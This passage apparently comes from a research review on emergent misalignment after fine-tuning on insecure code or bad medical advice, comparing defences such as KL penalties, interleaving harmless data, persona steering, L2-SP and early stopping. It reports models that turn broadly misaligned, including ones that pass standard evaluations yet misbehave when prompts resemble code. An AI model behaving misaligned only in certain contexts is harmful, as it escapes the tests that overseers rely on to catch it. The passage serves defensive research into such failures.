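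LDIFS had protected CLIP's old abilities very well, but here it made almost no difference. It left even the narrow misbehaviour unchanged, which suggests that the penalty was too weak to constrain the model at any strength tested, up to 1.0. So the result is poor evidence that protecting features cannot help. A stronger penalty might have reduced the broad misbehaviour, but it might also have interfered with learning the task.

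Interleaving looked best in this table because it prevented most of the broad misbehaviour and hardly affected the legitimate tasks. But on the security data, 26% of answers to general questions were incoherent with interleaving, compared with 19% without any defence and fewer than 2% with the KL penalty.

An expanded 2026 version of the same paper tested how a KL penalty and mixing in harmless data affect reinforcement learning on school mathematics. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With a weak KL penalty (strength 0.1), the model reached 88%. With a penalty ten times stronger, it reached only 61%, below its starting accuracy. Mixing in 5% harmless data left accuracy at 91%.

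The expanded paper also tests adding a harmful "persona" direction to the model's features during training and removing it afterwards. The idea is the same as supplying a shortcut during training. In single runs with Qwen2.5-32B, this cut broad misbehaviour to about 1% or less on all four datasets. But it also prevented most of the learning on the legal, medical and security examples, and a mild version lowered accuracy in the mathematics experiment from 91% to 66%.

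Drake and Eberstadt found that steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions did not cause a rise. The optimiser apparently compensated for the steering by strengthening the misaligned tendency in the weights, and that change remained after the steering stopped.

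They also tested L2-SP, which penalises distance from the pretrained weights, during full fine-tuning on insecure code. Broad misbehaviour stayed at about 1% or less at every penalty strength, and the strongest penalty eliminated the insecure coding. Full fine-tuning without the penalty had caused almost no broad misbehaviour in this setting, so the test shows only that the penalty did not create it, not whether L2-SP would prevent it in a model that would otherwise misbehave.

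Stopping training earlier limits the change to the model without adding a penalty. Schreiber and Goldstein examined seven runs in which training on insecure code had caused broad misbehaviour. In five, they found an earlier checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was not significantly more misaligned than the model trained on secure code. For GPT-4o, where they could not inspect checkpoints, lowering the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping was less reliable on medical data, whose subject is closer to the harmful behaviour the test measures.

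A model that scores low on the standard questions may also misbehave only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they asked the model to write its answers as Python strings, 25% were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, the rate for Python strings was still 22.3%.

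Training on harmless conversations after the insecure code had the same weakness. Models could pass the ordinary test after 10,000 such examples and still misbehave when a prompt resembled code. Kaczér and colleagues tested interleaving without cues of this kind, so their results may overstate how much misbehaviour interleaving removed. The same could be true of the KL penalty, which Dubiński and colleagues did not test. Schreiber and Goldstein tested early stopping with adversarial prompts and got different results from two models. With early stopping, DeepSeek-V3.1 deteriorated about as much as a copy trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like its fully trained, misaligned version.
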